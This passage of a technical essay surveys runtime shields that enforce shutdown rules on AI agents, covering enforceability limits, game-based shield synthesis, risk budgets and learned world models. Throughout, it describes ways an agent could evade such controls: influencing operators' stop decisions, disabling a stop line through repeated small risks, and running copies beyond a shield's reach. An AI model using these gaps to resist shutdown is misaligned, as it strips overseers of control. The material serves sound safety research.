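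Proposition 1 shows how irreversibility limits enforcement. An edit automaton can enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because it can hold each payment until the confirmation arrives. A shield has to decide on the payment at once. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with a run in which the confirmation would have followed. If it allows the payment, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come. The same problem arises with a rule that a robot may unplug the stop line to clean the connector, provided that it eventually plugs the line back in, because a shield can't delay the unplugging until the line has been plugged back in.

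Giving the shield extra powers does not help. If it substitutes a different action for the payment, it is no longer transparent, and if it substitutes an equivalent one, the problem returns. A shield that decides at random must still allow each step of x with probability 1, so it allows all of them with probability 1. Schneider left open how much a monitor would gain from information about the future. According to Ray, prediction does not enlarge the class of enforceable rules in this setting, though a shield can still use it to decide when to act.

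An enforceable rule may still contain a mistake, and one obvious check is whether it ever forbids anything. Ray proves that no program can perform this check for every rule if rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. Such counters are enough to imitate a Minsky machine, a very simple kind of computer. For any Minsky machine, Ray constructs a rule that forbids something exactly when the machine halts. A program that could check every rule could therefore decide whether any Minsky machine halts, which no program can do. A shield can still enforce such a rule step by step, but the designer may not be able to find out in advance whether it will ever block anything.

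The check becomes possible if counters only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and the counts for different recipients or accounts stay separate. Once a counter passes the largest number used in any test, its exact value no longer matters, so a program has only finitely many cases to search. The search needs memory that grows polynomially with the length of the rule (the complexity class PSPACE), though it may be slow. Spending caps meet these conditions, and so does the rule that an agent must send nothing after the user revokes its access. That rule is very close to a stop order and needs only a flag set by the revocation. "Halt within k steps" needs a flag and a counter, so designers can check the basic shutdown rules too. The check does not show whether the rule's definition of "send" covers every way of sending.

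### Rules that compare runs

The rules so far apply to each run separately. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, study rules that apply to all of a system's runs taken together. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's traces is one of those sets. One of their examples is a limit of one second on the mean response time over all runs. A single slow run does not by itself break this rule, because the other runs may be fast enough to keep the mean within the limit.

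"Do not lower the chance that the operators press the stop button" is also a rule of this kind. Suppose the robot can send the operators a report before it reaches the checkpoint. The trace records whether it sent the report and whether they pressed the button, but not how likely they were to press it. That chance depends on all the ways the run could have gone after the report and how likely each one was. To tell whether the report lowered the chance, we also need the chance of a press without the report, which depends on runs in which the robot doesn't send it. In Thornley's model, described earlier, f is the chance with the report and g is the chance without it, and the rule requires f to be at least g.

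Suppose the robot works in two buildings. In the first, the operators press the button half the time, whatever the robot reports. In the second, they press it half the time if they receive no report, but only one time in ten if the robot reports that all is well. If the robot sends this report in both buildings and nobody presses the button, the two traces are identical, but the report broke the rule only in the second building. A monitor that has only the trace must treat the report the same way in both. Blocking the report interferes with permitted behavior in the first building, and allowing it lets through a violation in the second, so the monitor cannot be both sound and transparent.

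A monitor programmed with how the operators respond to each report could distinguish the buildings. The rule would then reduce to "do not send this report in the second building", which is an ordinary safety property. But someone would have to supply those response rates for every report the robot might send.

Comparing actual runs helps with some hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule k-safety if at most k partial runs are enough to prove a violation, and they show how to check it by treating k copies of the system as one larger system. A designer could use two copies to test whether a secret input ever changes a robot's visible behavior. Averages are harder to check because no finite set of observed runs can prove that a system breaks the limit on mean response time. Further runs with quick responses could always bring the mean down. Similarly, an auditor who finds that presses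 become rarer after reports has statistical evidence, which may be strong, but no bad prefix for a shield to act on.

Some rules that mention other runs are easier to monitor. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition concerns what would happen if someone gave an order, even in a run where nobody does. In the corridor, that depends on whether the line is intact and whether the robot would obey. A monitor can inspect the line at any moment, so it can check that part without information about other runs.

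### Stricter rules as substitutes

When a monitor cannot enforce a rule exactly, the standard workaround is to enforce a stricter rule, chosen so that every run that obeys it also obeys the original. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent secret information from leaking already work this way, because the exact rule against leaks compares runs. For response times, Clarkson and Schneider suggest setting a maximum for each run instead of limiting the mean across runs. However, the stricter rule also forbids some harmless runs, and in the extreme case it forbids every run.

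To keep an agent from influencing the decision to stop it, a designer might ban every message to the operators about shutdown. This ban is a safety property if the shield can recognize such messages. But the agent then couldn't warn that stopping now would leave a valve open, or ask whether a suspicious order is genuine. It also couldn't report a frayed stop line, which the 2015 conditions for corrigibility require it to do.

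A ban on statements about shutdown is also too narrow. A robot that falsely reports a clear floor hasn't mentioned shutdown, but it may have persuaded the operators to let it carry on. To rule out all influence, the ban would have to cover everything the operators can see the robot do, which would leave a useful robot very little it could do. Even silence can influence the operators, because if they rely on the robot to report its own faults, they are less likely to stop a robot that the shield keeps quiet than one that reports honestly. Whether the ban counts as a stricter rule therefore depends on whether we compare the robot with a silent one or an honest one.

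A more promising substitute is to allow only reports in a fixed format, with values that the shield can check against the sensor log. The robot could then report an open valve or a frayed line, but it couldn't plead or invent an all-clear. It could still choose which true reports to send and when. A fixed schedule would remove that choice, but the reports would then come more from the sensors than from the agent. Operators would lose any useful advice that doesn't fit the format, and they might still draw the wrong conclusion from correct readings.

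"Every copy halts within k steps of the order" is a safety property, but a shield cannot stop a copy running on someone else's server, just as Schneider's monitor cannot stop time from passing. The shield has to block the copying itself, which it can do if all of the agent's file and network commands pass through it. A ban on copying also forbids harmless backups and helper programs that would have stopped when told to. A designer could make an exception for helpers that run behind the same shield.

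The table applies these results to the four kinds of avoidance, assuming the shield has correct information about the facts each rule mentions.

| Kind of avoidance | Rule | Logical form | Can a shield enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a stop order | Halt within k steps of the order | Safety | Exactly, if the shield receives the order and can halt the agent |
| Ignoring a stop order | Halt eventually | Liveness | Only by a stricter substitute, such as a limit of k steps |
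| Disabling the stop mechanism | Take no action that directly cuts the line | Safety | Exactly |
| Disabling the stop mechanism | Never cut the line, even by accident | Safety, but chance plays a part | Only by a stricter substitute, such as staying off the ramp |
| Influencing the decision | Do not lower the chance of a press | Hyperproperty | Only by a stricter substitute, such as a ban on all influence the operators could notice; fixed-format reports only limit it |
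| Continuing through a copy or successor | Every copy halts within k steps of the order | Safety, but copies may be out of reach | Only by a stricter substitute, such as a ban on copies outside the shield; not at all once such a copy is running |

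## How a shield is computed when the environment is known

We found the substitute rule "stay off the ramp" by noticing that a robot on the ramp may slide. Designers can't count on noticing every such trap, so researchers have developed algorithms that derive the stricter rule from the original one and a model of the environment. This section assumes that the model is correct.

### From a rule to a game

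The standard method, from Alshiekh and colleagues, starts with the rule, which the designer writes as a safety automaton, a state machine much like Schneider's. At each step the automaton reads the agent's action a and a label l, which records the facts the rule depends on, such as "line intact". A run obeys the rule if the automaton never leaves its safe states. Designers often start with a formula in linear temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" (G) and "at the next step" (X), and a standard algorithm turns the formula into an automaton. "Never cut the line" becomes G(intact), and "halt within two steps of the order" becomes G(order → (X halted ∨ XX halted)), where → means "if … then" and ∨ means "or".

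A second automaton, the abstraction, describes the environment. It must accept every sequence of labels and actions that can occur. It may also accept some that can't, and it can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule. An abstraction of the corridor can leave out the parcel and the rewards. It can even leave out the 20% figure, as long as it records that a robot on the ramp may slide into the lever.

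The algorithm then runs the two machines side by side as a game between the agent and the environment. Each game state g = (q, m) pairs a state q of the rule automaton with a state m of the abstraction. In each round the environment picks a label l, the agent picks an action a, and both machines move:

δ(g, l, a) = (δ_rule(q, l, a), δ_env(m, l, a))

The agent loses if the rule automaton reaches an unsafe state while the environment's behavior still fits the abstraction. If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the agent wins automatically, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction.

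Next, the algorithm computes the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can keep from ever losing, whatever the environment does. It starts with every state in which the agent has not yet lost, and removes any state where, for some label, every action leads outside the set. Each removal can leave other states without a good action, so the algorithm repeats this step until it has no more states to remove. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the whole computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

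The shield then follows directly from W:

- Before the agent's choice (pre-shielding), the shield offers the list {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.
- After the agent's choice (post-shielding), it passes on the proposed action a if δ(g, l, a) ∈ W. Otherwise it substitutes a fixed action a′ with δ(g, l, a′) ∈ W.

In post-shielding, the agent can also submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the first action that stays in W.

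In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a water tank holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 liters per second, between 0 and 1 liter per second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield blocks opening the valve above level 93. Three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would raise the level from 93 to 99, which is allowed, but from 94 to 100, which is not. The shield has to act at level 94, before any violation, because the agent could not close the valve again in time if nothing flowed out.

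### The corridor solved by hand

We can solve the corridor by hand. This is easier if we let the agent move first and the environment respond, as Könighofer and colleagues do, and split the trip up the ramp into two steps, the turn and whatever happens on the ramp.

| Position | What the robot can do | What may follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever (line cut) | Anything | The line stays cut | Unsafe |
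| Ramp | Anything | Return to the junction, or a slide into the lever | Losing |
| Junction | Turn onto the ramp | Ramp | Veto |
| Junction | Drive on | Checkpoint | Allow |
| Start | Drive on | Junction | Allow |
| Checkpoint | Drive on | Goal or permanent stop | Allow |

The lever is unsafe by definition. On the first pass, the algorithm removes the ramp because any action there could result in a slide. On the second pass, it removes nothing because a robot at the junction can still drive on to the checkpoint. The winning region therefore contains the start, the junction, the checkpoint and the two ways a run can end. At the junction, the shield blocks the turn onto the ramp, even though the ramp was never labeled unsafe.

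### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two theorems about such a shield. The first is correctness, meaning that if a run starts in the winning region W, it obeys the rule whatever the agent proposes, and the shield always has at least one action to offer. This follows by induction, since for every state in W and every label, some action leads back into W.

The second theorem, minimal interference, states that the shield blocks an action only when it must. For any blocked action, there is an environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which the action creates a nonzero probability of a violation, however the agent behaves afterward. We construct this environment by giving equal probability to every continuation that the abstraction allows. Once the agent has left W, some sequence of environment moves leads to a violation.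 Because the rule is a safety property, the violation comes after finitely many steps, each of which has a nonzero probability. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) adds that a safety rule has exactly one most permissive controller, which is not true of liveness rules.

Both theorems assume that the abstraction covers everything the real environment can do. If it also covers things the environment can't do, the shield can be overcautious. Corsi and colleagues, for example, divide a robot's continuous surroundings into grid cells and allow for every movement that could start anywhere in a cell. This is safe, but it can rule out harmless actions, and a finer grid takes longer to process. The shield's interference is therefore minimal only relative to the abstraction. If a ramp is slippery in the model, the shield blocks it even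 if the real ramp is dry.

An abstraction that covers too little is worse. Suppose the designer leaves out the lever and the robot slides into it. The label "line cut" then appears where the abstraction rules it out, which counts as a win for the agent. A shield that follows the formulas exactly allows every action from then on. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, add a component that detects such mismatches, pauses the agent and revises the specification. In the corridor, though, the pause would come after the robot had cut the line.

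### Allowing some risk

A shield that treats the environment as an opponent ignores how likely an event is. It would close the ramp even if the robot slid only once in a million trips. If the cable had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing by itself at each step, the environment could cut the line wherever the robot was, so the algorithm would remove every state and no shield would exist.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced shields that tolerate some risk. In the version that Könighofer and colleagues describe, the shield allows an action if the agent could afterward keep the probability of a violation within the next h steps at or below a limit ε. To find the lowest achievable probability x(s, h) from each state s, the algorithm works backward from the end of the horizon:

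x(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P gives their probabilities, which the designer must know. If s is unsafe, x is always 1, and for any other state x(s, 0) = 0.

Suppose the operators of the corridor accept a risk of 25%. A turn onto the ramp has a value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, because a robot that returns safely can then drive on without further risk. This is below 25%, so the shield allows the turn. When the robot returns, the calculation is the same, so the shield allows the next turn too. After four visits, the robot has cut the line with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and if the line is still intact, the shield allows a fifth visit.

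Könighofer and colleagues know about this problem and accept it. They consider the alternative, blocking an action because of risks the agent has already taken, hard to compute and conservative, since it restricts the agent even when those risks caused no harm. Accepting the problem may be reasonable for a drone in gusty wind, but it is much less reasonable for a stop line, because an agent that benefits when the line is cut has a reason to keep taking the risk until that happens.

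Many shields are instead δ-shields, which compare an action's risk with that of the safest available action. If the comparison is a ratio, the shield always blocks the ramp, because driving on carries no risk and 20% exceeds any multiple of zero. If it is a difference, a margin of 25 percentage points allows every visit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested a difference-based shield on a simulated power-management task with a 5% limit. A reward-seeking agent reached a bad state with probability 47.9%, the same as without a shield.

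### A risk budget for the whole run

The remedy is to keep a running total. Let V(s) be the lowest achievable probability of an eventual violation from state s, and Q(s, a) the lowest achievable after taking action a there. Heck and colleagues define the risk a run has incurred by step t, for an agent that doesn't randomize, as

Σ Pr(hₖ) · (Q(sₖ, aₖ) − V(sₖ)), for k = 0 to t

where Pr(hₖ) is the probability that the run would unfold as it did up to step k. If the operators allow a total risk of ν, the budget is ν − V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The shield allows an action if the total stays within the budget, and otherwise insists on the safest actions.

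In the corridor, V is 0 wherever the line is intact and the robot is not on the ramp, so a 25% limit leaves a budget of 0.25. The shield allows the first visit, which uses 0.2. The robot returns with the line intact 80% of the time, so a second visit would add 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and bring the total to 0.36, and the shield vetoes it. The robot can fetch its parcel once and then has to drive on, for an expected reward of 0.7, compared with 0.5 under the strict shield. It cuts the line in one run out of five, which the operators have agreed to.

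In the corridor this total equals the exact risk, but in other environments it can underestimate the risk. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into an east or a west corridor, each with a shortcut that always cuts the line, and the limit is 50%. Taking the east shortcut gives a total of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is within the limit, and the west shortcut gives the same total. The shield therefore allows both, and a robot that takes the shortcut in whichever corridor it enters cuts the line on every run.

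No shield can solve this without blocking some acceptable agents. If the shield vetoes the east shortcut, it interferes with a robot that would have behaved well in the west, whose overall risk is just 50%. If it allows the east shortcut, it has to veto the west one, which interferes with a robot that misbehaves only in the west. Heck and colleagues use a similar example to prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with only five states in which no shield can keep every agent within the limit without interfering with an acceptable one. Such a limit is a hyperproperty, which means it depends on the agent's whole set of possible runs, but the shield observes only one run.

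A shield can still keep to the limit if it gives up some permissiveness. It can assume the worst about every path the run did not take, but in the experiments this allowed no more than the strict shield did. It can also divide the budget in advance, for example by always allowing the east shortcut and never the west one. Heck and colleagues build such shields from logs of an agent's choices. They start with the strict shield, add one recorded choice at a time, and keep that choice only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. In the power-management task, this shield reduced the risk from 47.9% to 5.0% and allowed 84.8% of the agent's actions, compared with 77.1% for the strict shield. They can also add choices while the agent is in use, but only between runs, because adding them during a run can let the total risk exceed the limit.

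In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), the agent decides how to divide the risk budget. The state includes the remaining risk q, and with each action the agent assigns an allowance to every possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these allowances may not exceed q, and each state must receive at least its unavoidable risk. A robot with q = 0.25 that turns onto the ramp has a 0.2 probability of cutting the line, and it must assign 1 to that outcome. Since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × α ≤ 0.25, the allowance α for a safe return is at most 0.0625, which is too little for a second visit because each visit carries a risk of 0.2. The robot could still choose at random, going again with probability 0.3125, which would use up the allowance exactly.

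Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that depends only on this extended state keeps the total risk within the original limit, both during and after training. Before the coin toss, the robot has to commit its allowance to one corridor or split it between the two, so it can no longer use the full amount in both. However, the agent has to learn how to assign allowances as well as how to act, so the shield no longer works with every agent. Training took slightly longer than without a shield in most of their tests, and much longer in two.

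*RECREG* (2026) tracks risk more simply. Before the learned policy takes each action, the shield checks that a known backup policy could take over afterward with a risk below that step's allowance. The total risk can't exceed the sum of the allowances. This method would count two visits to the ramp as a risk of 0.4 instead of 0.36, so it is slightly stricter, but it doesn't need to calculate the probability of the run so far.

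### Computing cost

The time needed to solve a game grows only linearly with its size, but the game can be enormous. Each yes-or-no fact that the state must record doubles the number of states, so twenty such facts give about a million. The size therefore depends heavily on which facts the designer can leave out. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ignored the coins when they computed a shield for a version of Pac-Man, and still had more than 100,000 states. Alshiekh and colleagues needed at most two seconds for each of the grid worlds, the simulated car and the water tank, and Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle environments with billions of states. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) see the lack of software for adding such shields to standard training programs as the main obstacle to wider use, and they provide such software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*.

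When the full game is too large, a shield can analyze just the states the agent could reach soon. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield that does this in the time between decisions. A service robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until the next crossing, so the shield can check the options there before the robot arrives. However, the guarantee covers only a limited number of steps. A shield that looks ten steps ahead would let an agent schedule a command that cuts the stop line next week, unless the rule treats scheduling the command as a violation.

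Rules may also change while the agent is running, for instance when a robot discovers a new obstacle. Corsi and colleagues compute one shield per possible rule in advance, which took minutes in their experiments. They then combine the relevant shields as needed, which took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. The combined shield allows only the actions that every component allows. That can leave no action even if each component alone leaves one, so the algorithm must remove losing states again. The same conflict can arise when a designer adds a shutdown rule to a shield that already prevents collisions.

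### When the shield cannot see the whole state

So far the shield has known exactly where the robot is. If it doesn't, it can track the set of states the robot might be in. After each action, it updates the set to include every state that the action could have led to and that fits the new observation. As *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) points out, this requires knowing only which transitions are possible, not how probable they are. The shield then allows an action only if every set that could result is winning. A set is winning if a single plan, based on what the shield can observe, ensures that the robot follows the rule from any state in the set.

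A set can be losing even if each state in it is winning. Suppose the robot's camera fails, and it may be at either of two junctions. One has the ramp on the left and a safe passage on the right, and the other is its mirror image. Each junction has a safe turn, but neither turn is safe at both. Better information can only help, since any smaller set inside a winning one is also winning, as *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) proves. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state.)

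Tracking sets of states takes a lot of computation, because n states form 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, finding a policy that is certain to reach a goal while avoiding bad states is EXPTIME-complete in this setting, so every exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. Programs that solve large logical formulas are often much faster in practice. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) speed up the computation further by splitting the environment into parts and computing a shield for each part in parallel.

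### Whether halting is a safe fallback

The robot with the broken camera could stay where it is, if standing still is one of its options. Every shield needs a safe action to fall back on when it vetoes a proposal. A safe action always exists inside the winning region, but a modeling error or an unexpected disturbance can push the agent outside it. Könighofer and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how to respond in that case, such as by braking, landing or taking the least risky action available.

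Halting isn't always safe, though it seems ideal for a rule about shutdown because a halted agent can't ignore an order or drive into a lever. A robot that stops on the slippery ramp may still slide, and a drone that switches off its motors falls. Halting can also break another rule. Georgescu and colleagues describe a mine whose pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping could then cause an explosion. Their initial specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, running the pump breaks the methane rule and stopping it breaks the water rule.

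Their system responds by revising the assumptions about the environment and, if that is not enough, weakening the rules themselves. This would be dangerous for a shutdown rule, because the system might weaken the rule that keeps the agent under control. It is safer for the designer to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

A designer can check whether halting is safe by including it in the game as an ordinary action with its real consequences. Halting is then a valid fallback in exactly those states where it leads back into the winning region. If stopping takes time, the shield must restrict the agent's actions before a stop order arrives. Suppose a drone must be on the ground within three steps of a stop order and can descend ten meters per step. The order may come at any time, so the shield never lets the drone climb above thirty meters.

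## Shields built on learned models of the environment

The calculations in the previous section assumed a correct model. Designers often have to learn part of the model from data, and the effect on the shield's guarantee depends on which part. They may know every possible transition but not the probabilities, or they may have only samples of what each action does. If the agent works from camera images, they may even have to learn the list of states.

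### When only the probabilities are unknown

Operators who accept no risk can use the strict shield, which doesn't use probabilities. They need to know the probabilities only if that shield forbids too much and they decide to accept some risk.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds shields from a learned model. The program starts with a map of the possible transitions. While the agent learns, the program counts how often each action leads to each next state, and every 1,000 episodes it computes new estimates of the transition probabilities and a new shield. Most versions estimate an interval for each probability. A robust shield, the default, assumes the worst values in the intervals, and an optimistic shield assumes the best. The default shield allows an action if the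 agent could afterward keep the risk of a violation within 100 steps at or below 5%. If no action meets that limit, the shield allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

A robust shield makes it hard to learn from scratch because it blocks untried actions as well as those that have proved dangerous, so the agent never collects the data that could show that an untried action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore have the agent pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of its steps. In the corridor, this exploration alone would make a robot that otherwise drove straight on go up the ramp on one run in 40 and cut the line on about one run in 200.

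The learned shields reduced violations in most of the five test environments. In one, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, its final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, compared with 4.5% for a shield that used the true probabilities and about 4% for the default learned shield. The learned shield was also more restrictive, and the agent earned a reward of 8.3 instead of 19.9.

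Pessimism did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft collision avoidance task, the agent first found an imperfect route and collected most of its data there. The extra data narrowed the intervals for that route and made it look safer than the alternatives, so the robust shield kept the agent on it.

How far the shield looked ahead could matter even more. In an environment called crossroads, the agent chooses one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other is risky but gives more reward. With a shield that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With a shield that looked ahead 100 steps, 0.0% were unsafe.

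### Learning probabilities with a margin of error

Suppose the operators don't know how slippery the ramp is, so they test it by sending the robot up ten times. If the true slide probability is 20% per trip, there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that the robot never slides during the test. The obvious estimate of the slide probability would then be 0/10 = 0, and a shield that relies on this estimate would leave the ramp open permanently.

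Ten clean trips are also compatible with a fairly slippery ramp. If the slide probability is p, they occur with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 26%, the 95% upper bound on p. If the operators accept a risk of up to 25%, a shield that uses this bound keeps the ramp closed. The true risk is 20%, so the shield is overcautious, but the operators can't tell that from the ten trips alone.

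*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield on intervals of this kind. Its formula allows for error in both directions, so after ten clean trips the upper limit is 31%. The guarantee requires the intervals for all of the model's transitions to be right at once. If there are ψ transitions and each interval has a probability of at most τ of being wrong, they are all right with probability at least 1 − ψτ. For 95% confidence in a model with 1,000 transitions, each interval therefore needs 99.995% confidence. To bring a one-sided upper bound below 1%, the operators need 299 clean trips at 95% confidence and 986 at 99.995%, only about 3.3 times as many.

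The shield then treats the uncertainty as an opponent that picks the worst probabilities the intervals allow. It uses a function β, which equals 1 in every state where the agent has broken the rule and satisfies the following condition in every other state s:

β(s) ≥ min over actions a of [max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · β(s′)]

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of probability distributions that fit the intervals, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. β(s) is an upper bound on the risk from s if the agent acts as safely as it can. As in the risk-budget method described earlier, the agent assigns an allowance to every possible next state. Each allowance must be at least β(s′), and the average allowance under the worst probabilities may not exceed the remaining budget. In the corridor, a trip up the ramp has a worst-case risk of 0.31, above the budget of 0.25. The shield forbids the robot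 from going up with certainty, but would let it go up with probability 0.81, since 0.81 × 0.31 is about 0.25.

If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy the shield allows keeps the risk within the limit in the real environment, both during and after training. With more samples, the intervals shrink, and under some further assumptions the shield eventually allows policies nearly as good as the best safe one.

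Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a version of Pac-Man, using between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. They also built comparison shields that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. These often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, even when the agent earned high rewards. The interval shields met the required level, but they reduced the agent's reward when samples were few, and in a slippery Pac-Man maze the intervals were at first too wide for any shield to meet the limit. Each result comes from only three training runs with 15 test episodes each. Even if all 45 episodes were free of violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation probability would be 6.4%, so the tests can reveal a bad shield but can't confirm a 5%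 limit, which depends on the theorem.

The method also needs to know which outcomes are possible, because no number of clean trips can prove that a slide never happens. Without this knowledge, the shield has to assume in the worst case that any action might cut the line. The usual solution is to assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. The shield can then rule out unseen outcomes once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed ones add up to nearly 1. After ten clean trips, the lower bound on a safe return is 69%, so the shield could rule out a slide only by assuming that if robots can slide on the ramp, they do so more than 31% of the time. Longer testing would allow a lower minimum, but the probability of a cable failure that happens once in a million trips would still fall below it.

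### Learning the state description as well

Counting outcomes requires a list of states, which an agent that sees only camera images doesn't have. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding for such agents. The agent learns a world model that compresses its observations into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how each action will change it. A second network labels latent states as safe or unsafe, and its mistakes are a separate source of error. Before each action, the shield simulates 10 or 20 short futures. If too many contain a violation, the shield tries other actions, and if it finds no safe one, it picks an action at random.

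The table compares this shield with no shield and with a shield that can look ahead by running the environment's own program. Each figure is an average over five trained agents. In the grid tasks, the agent must avoid red squares. In the driving task, a car must stop short of a cliff, and half the time its controls stick and repeat the previous action.

| Task | Violations | No shield | Learned model | Environment's own program |
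|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | Per test episode | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fixed grid | Total in training | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Changing grids | Per test episode | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Changing grids | Total in training | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Cliff | Per test episode | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Cliff | Total in training | 157.6 | 91.8 | 80.4 |

The learned shield worked fairly well after training but prevented few violations during it, particularly on the changing grids. He et al. had to phase it in gradually, because a shield based on a poor model can block the exploration that would improve the model. Their method has no formal guarantee, and they note that the agent has to enter unsafe states to learn what they are. An agent would therefore have to cut a stop line to learn that cutting it is unsafe.

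In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) extended the method and developed a theory for it. Their shield simulates 512 futures of 15 steps, and another network estimates what would happen after that, which doubles the effective lookahead. They tested it on five Atari games with rules such as "don't crash the car". The shielded agent committed 97% fewer violations than the same agent without a shield in one game (10,936 versus 427,476) and 21% fewer in another (132,147 versus 167,933). Each figure comes from a single training run. In the second game, two other learning algorithms, both without shields, committed fewer violations than the shielded agent.

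Later work has brought better results but not an unconditional guarantee. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) applied shielding to simulated robots with continuous movement. In one task, the shielded agents committed 9,354 to 13,937 violations in a million frames, compared with 24,996 for an agent trained with penalties, and earned slightly less reward. The most recent version is part of *RECREG* (2026), which can use exact probabilities, estimate them, or learn the risk of each action directly. When it learns from images, its safety guarantee holds only if the world model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the real ones.

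### The cost of looking far ahead

Theorem 2 in the 2023 paper gives the model accuracy a shield needs to estimate the probability of staying safe for the next n steps with an error of at most ε. In every state, the distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state must be at most ε/n. The theorem's constants are correct if this distance is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities.

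To see where ε/n comes from, imagine that a real run and a simulated run start in the same state and stay together for as long as the probabilities allow. At each step, they separate with a probability of at most half the distance, or ε/2n. After n steps, they have separated with a probability of at most n × ε/2n = ε/2, so the model's error can shift the estimate by no more than that. The other ε/2 covers the random error from simulating a limited number of runs. To keep within it with probability 1 − δ, the shield needs at least

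m = (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

simulated runs. For an error of 1% and 99% confidence, m is about 106,000. The number of runs doesn't depend on how far the shield looks ahead, but the length of each run does.

| Steps ahead | Largest permitted distance in any state | Simulated steps per check |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0007 | 1.6 million |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 10.6 million |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 1.06 billion |

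A shield may have to do this before every action. The Atari experiments used far fewer runs and a much larger ε of 0.09. With those settings, the theorem supports only about 75% confidence per check, even if the model is accurate enough.

Safety guarantees can still weaken over long horizons when a shield does not use a world model. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) trains a network to estimate the lowest future cost achievable after each action (for example, with a cost of 1 per violation). If this estimate is never wrong by more than Δ, the expected total cost can exceed the agent's budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for costs. The bound multiplies the error by 200 at γ = 0.99, roughly a 100-step horizon, and by 20,000 at γ = 0.9999. In the second case, an error of 0.001 would allow an excess of 20, which makes the bound useless for a cost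 that should stay near zero.

These are worst-case figures. The actual error will be much smaller if the model is wrong only about things that don't affect safety, such as the color of the parcel. Designers can also shorten the horizon by forbidding the first step toward harm. A shield that treats a cut line as a violation doesn't have to predict whether the robot will later ignore an order, but as the crossroads result shows, it still has to look far enough ahead to predict the cut.

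### Accuracy where data are scarce

The theorem assumes accuracy in every state, an assumption Goodall and Belardinelli call "quite strong". They suggest that accuracy in the states relevant to safety may be enough. But a shield against shutdown avoidance has the least data on those states, because operators don't want many examples of disabled stop mechanisms.

Suppose a world model is trained on a million steps in the corridor, including ten safe trips up the ramp, and predicts that the ramp is always safe. The model assigns probabilities of 0% and 100% there, but the true ones are 20% and 80%, so the distance is 0.4, about 600 times the limit for a 15-step lookahead. If the model is right everywhere else, its average distance over the million steps is still only 0.000004, which looks excellent. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that safety cannot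 be inferred from predictive accuracy alone.

Meeting the condition by experience would be extremely expensive. The 2023 paper also gives a number of visits that is enough to learn a state's transitions to within a distance α:

m = (k²/α²) · ln(2k/δ)

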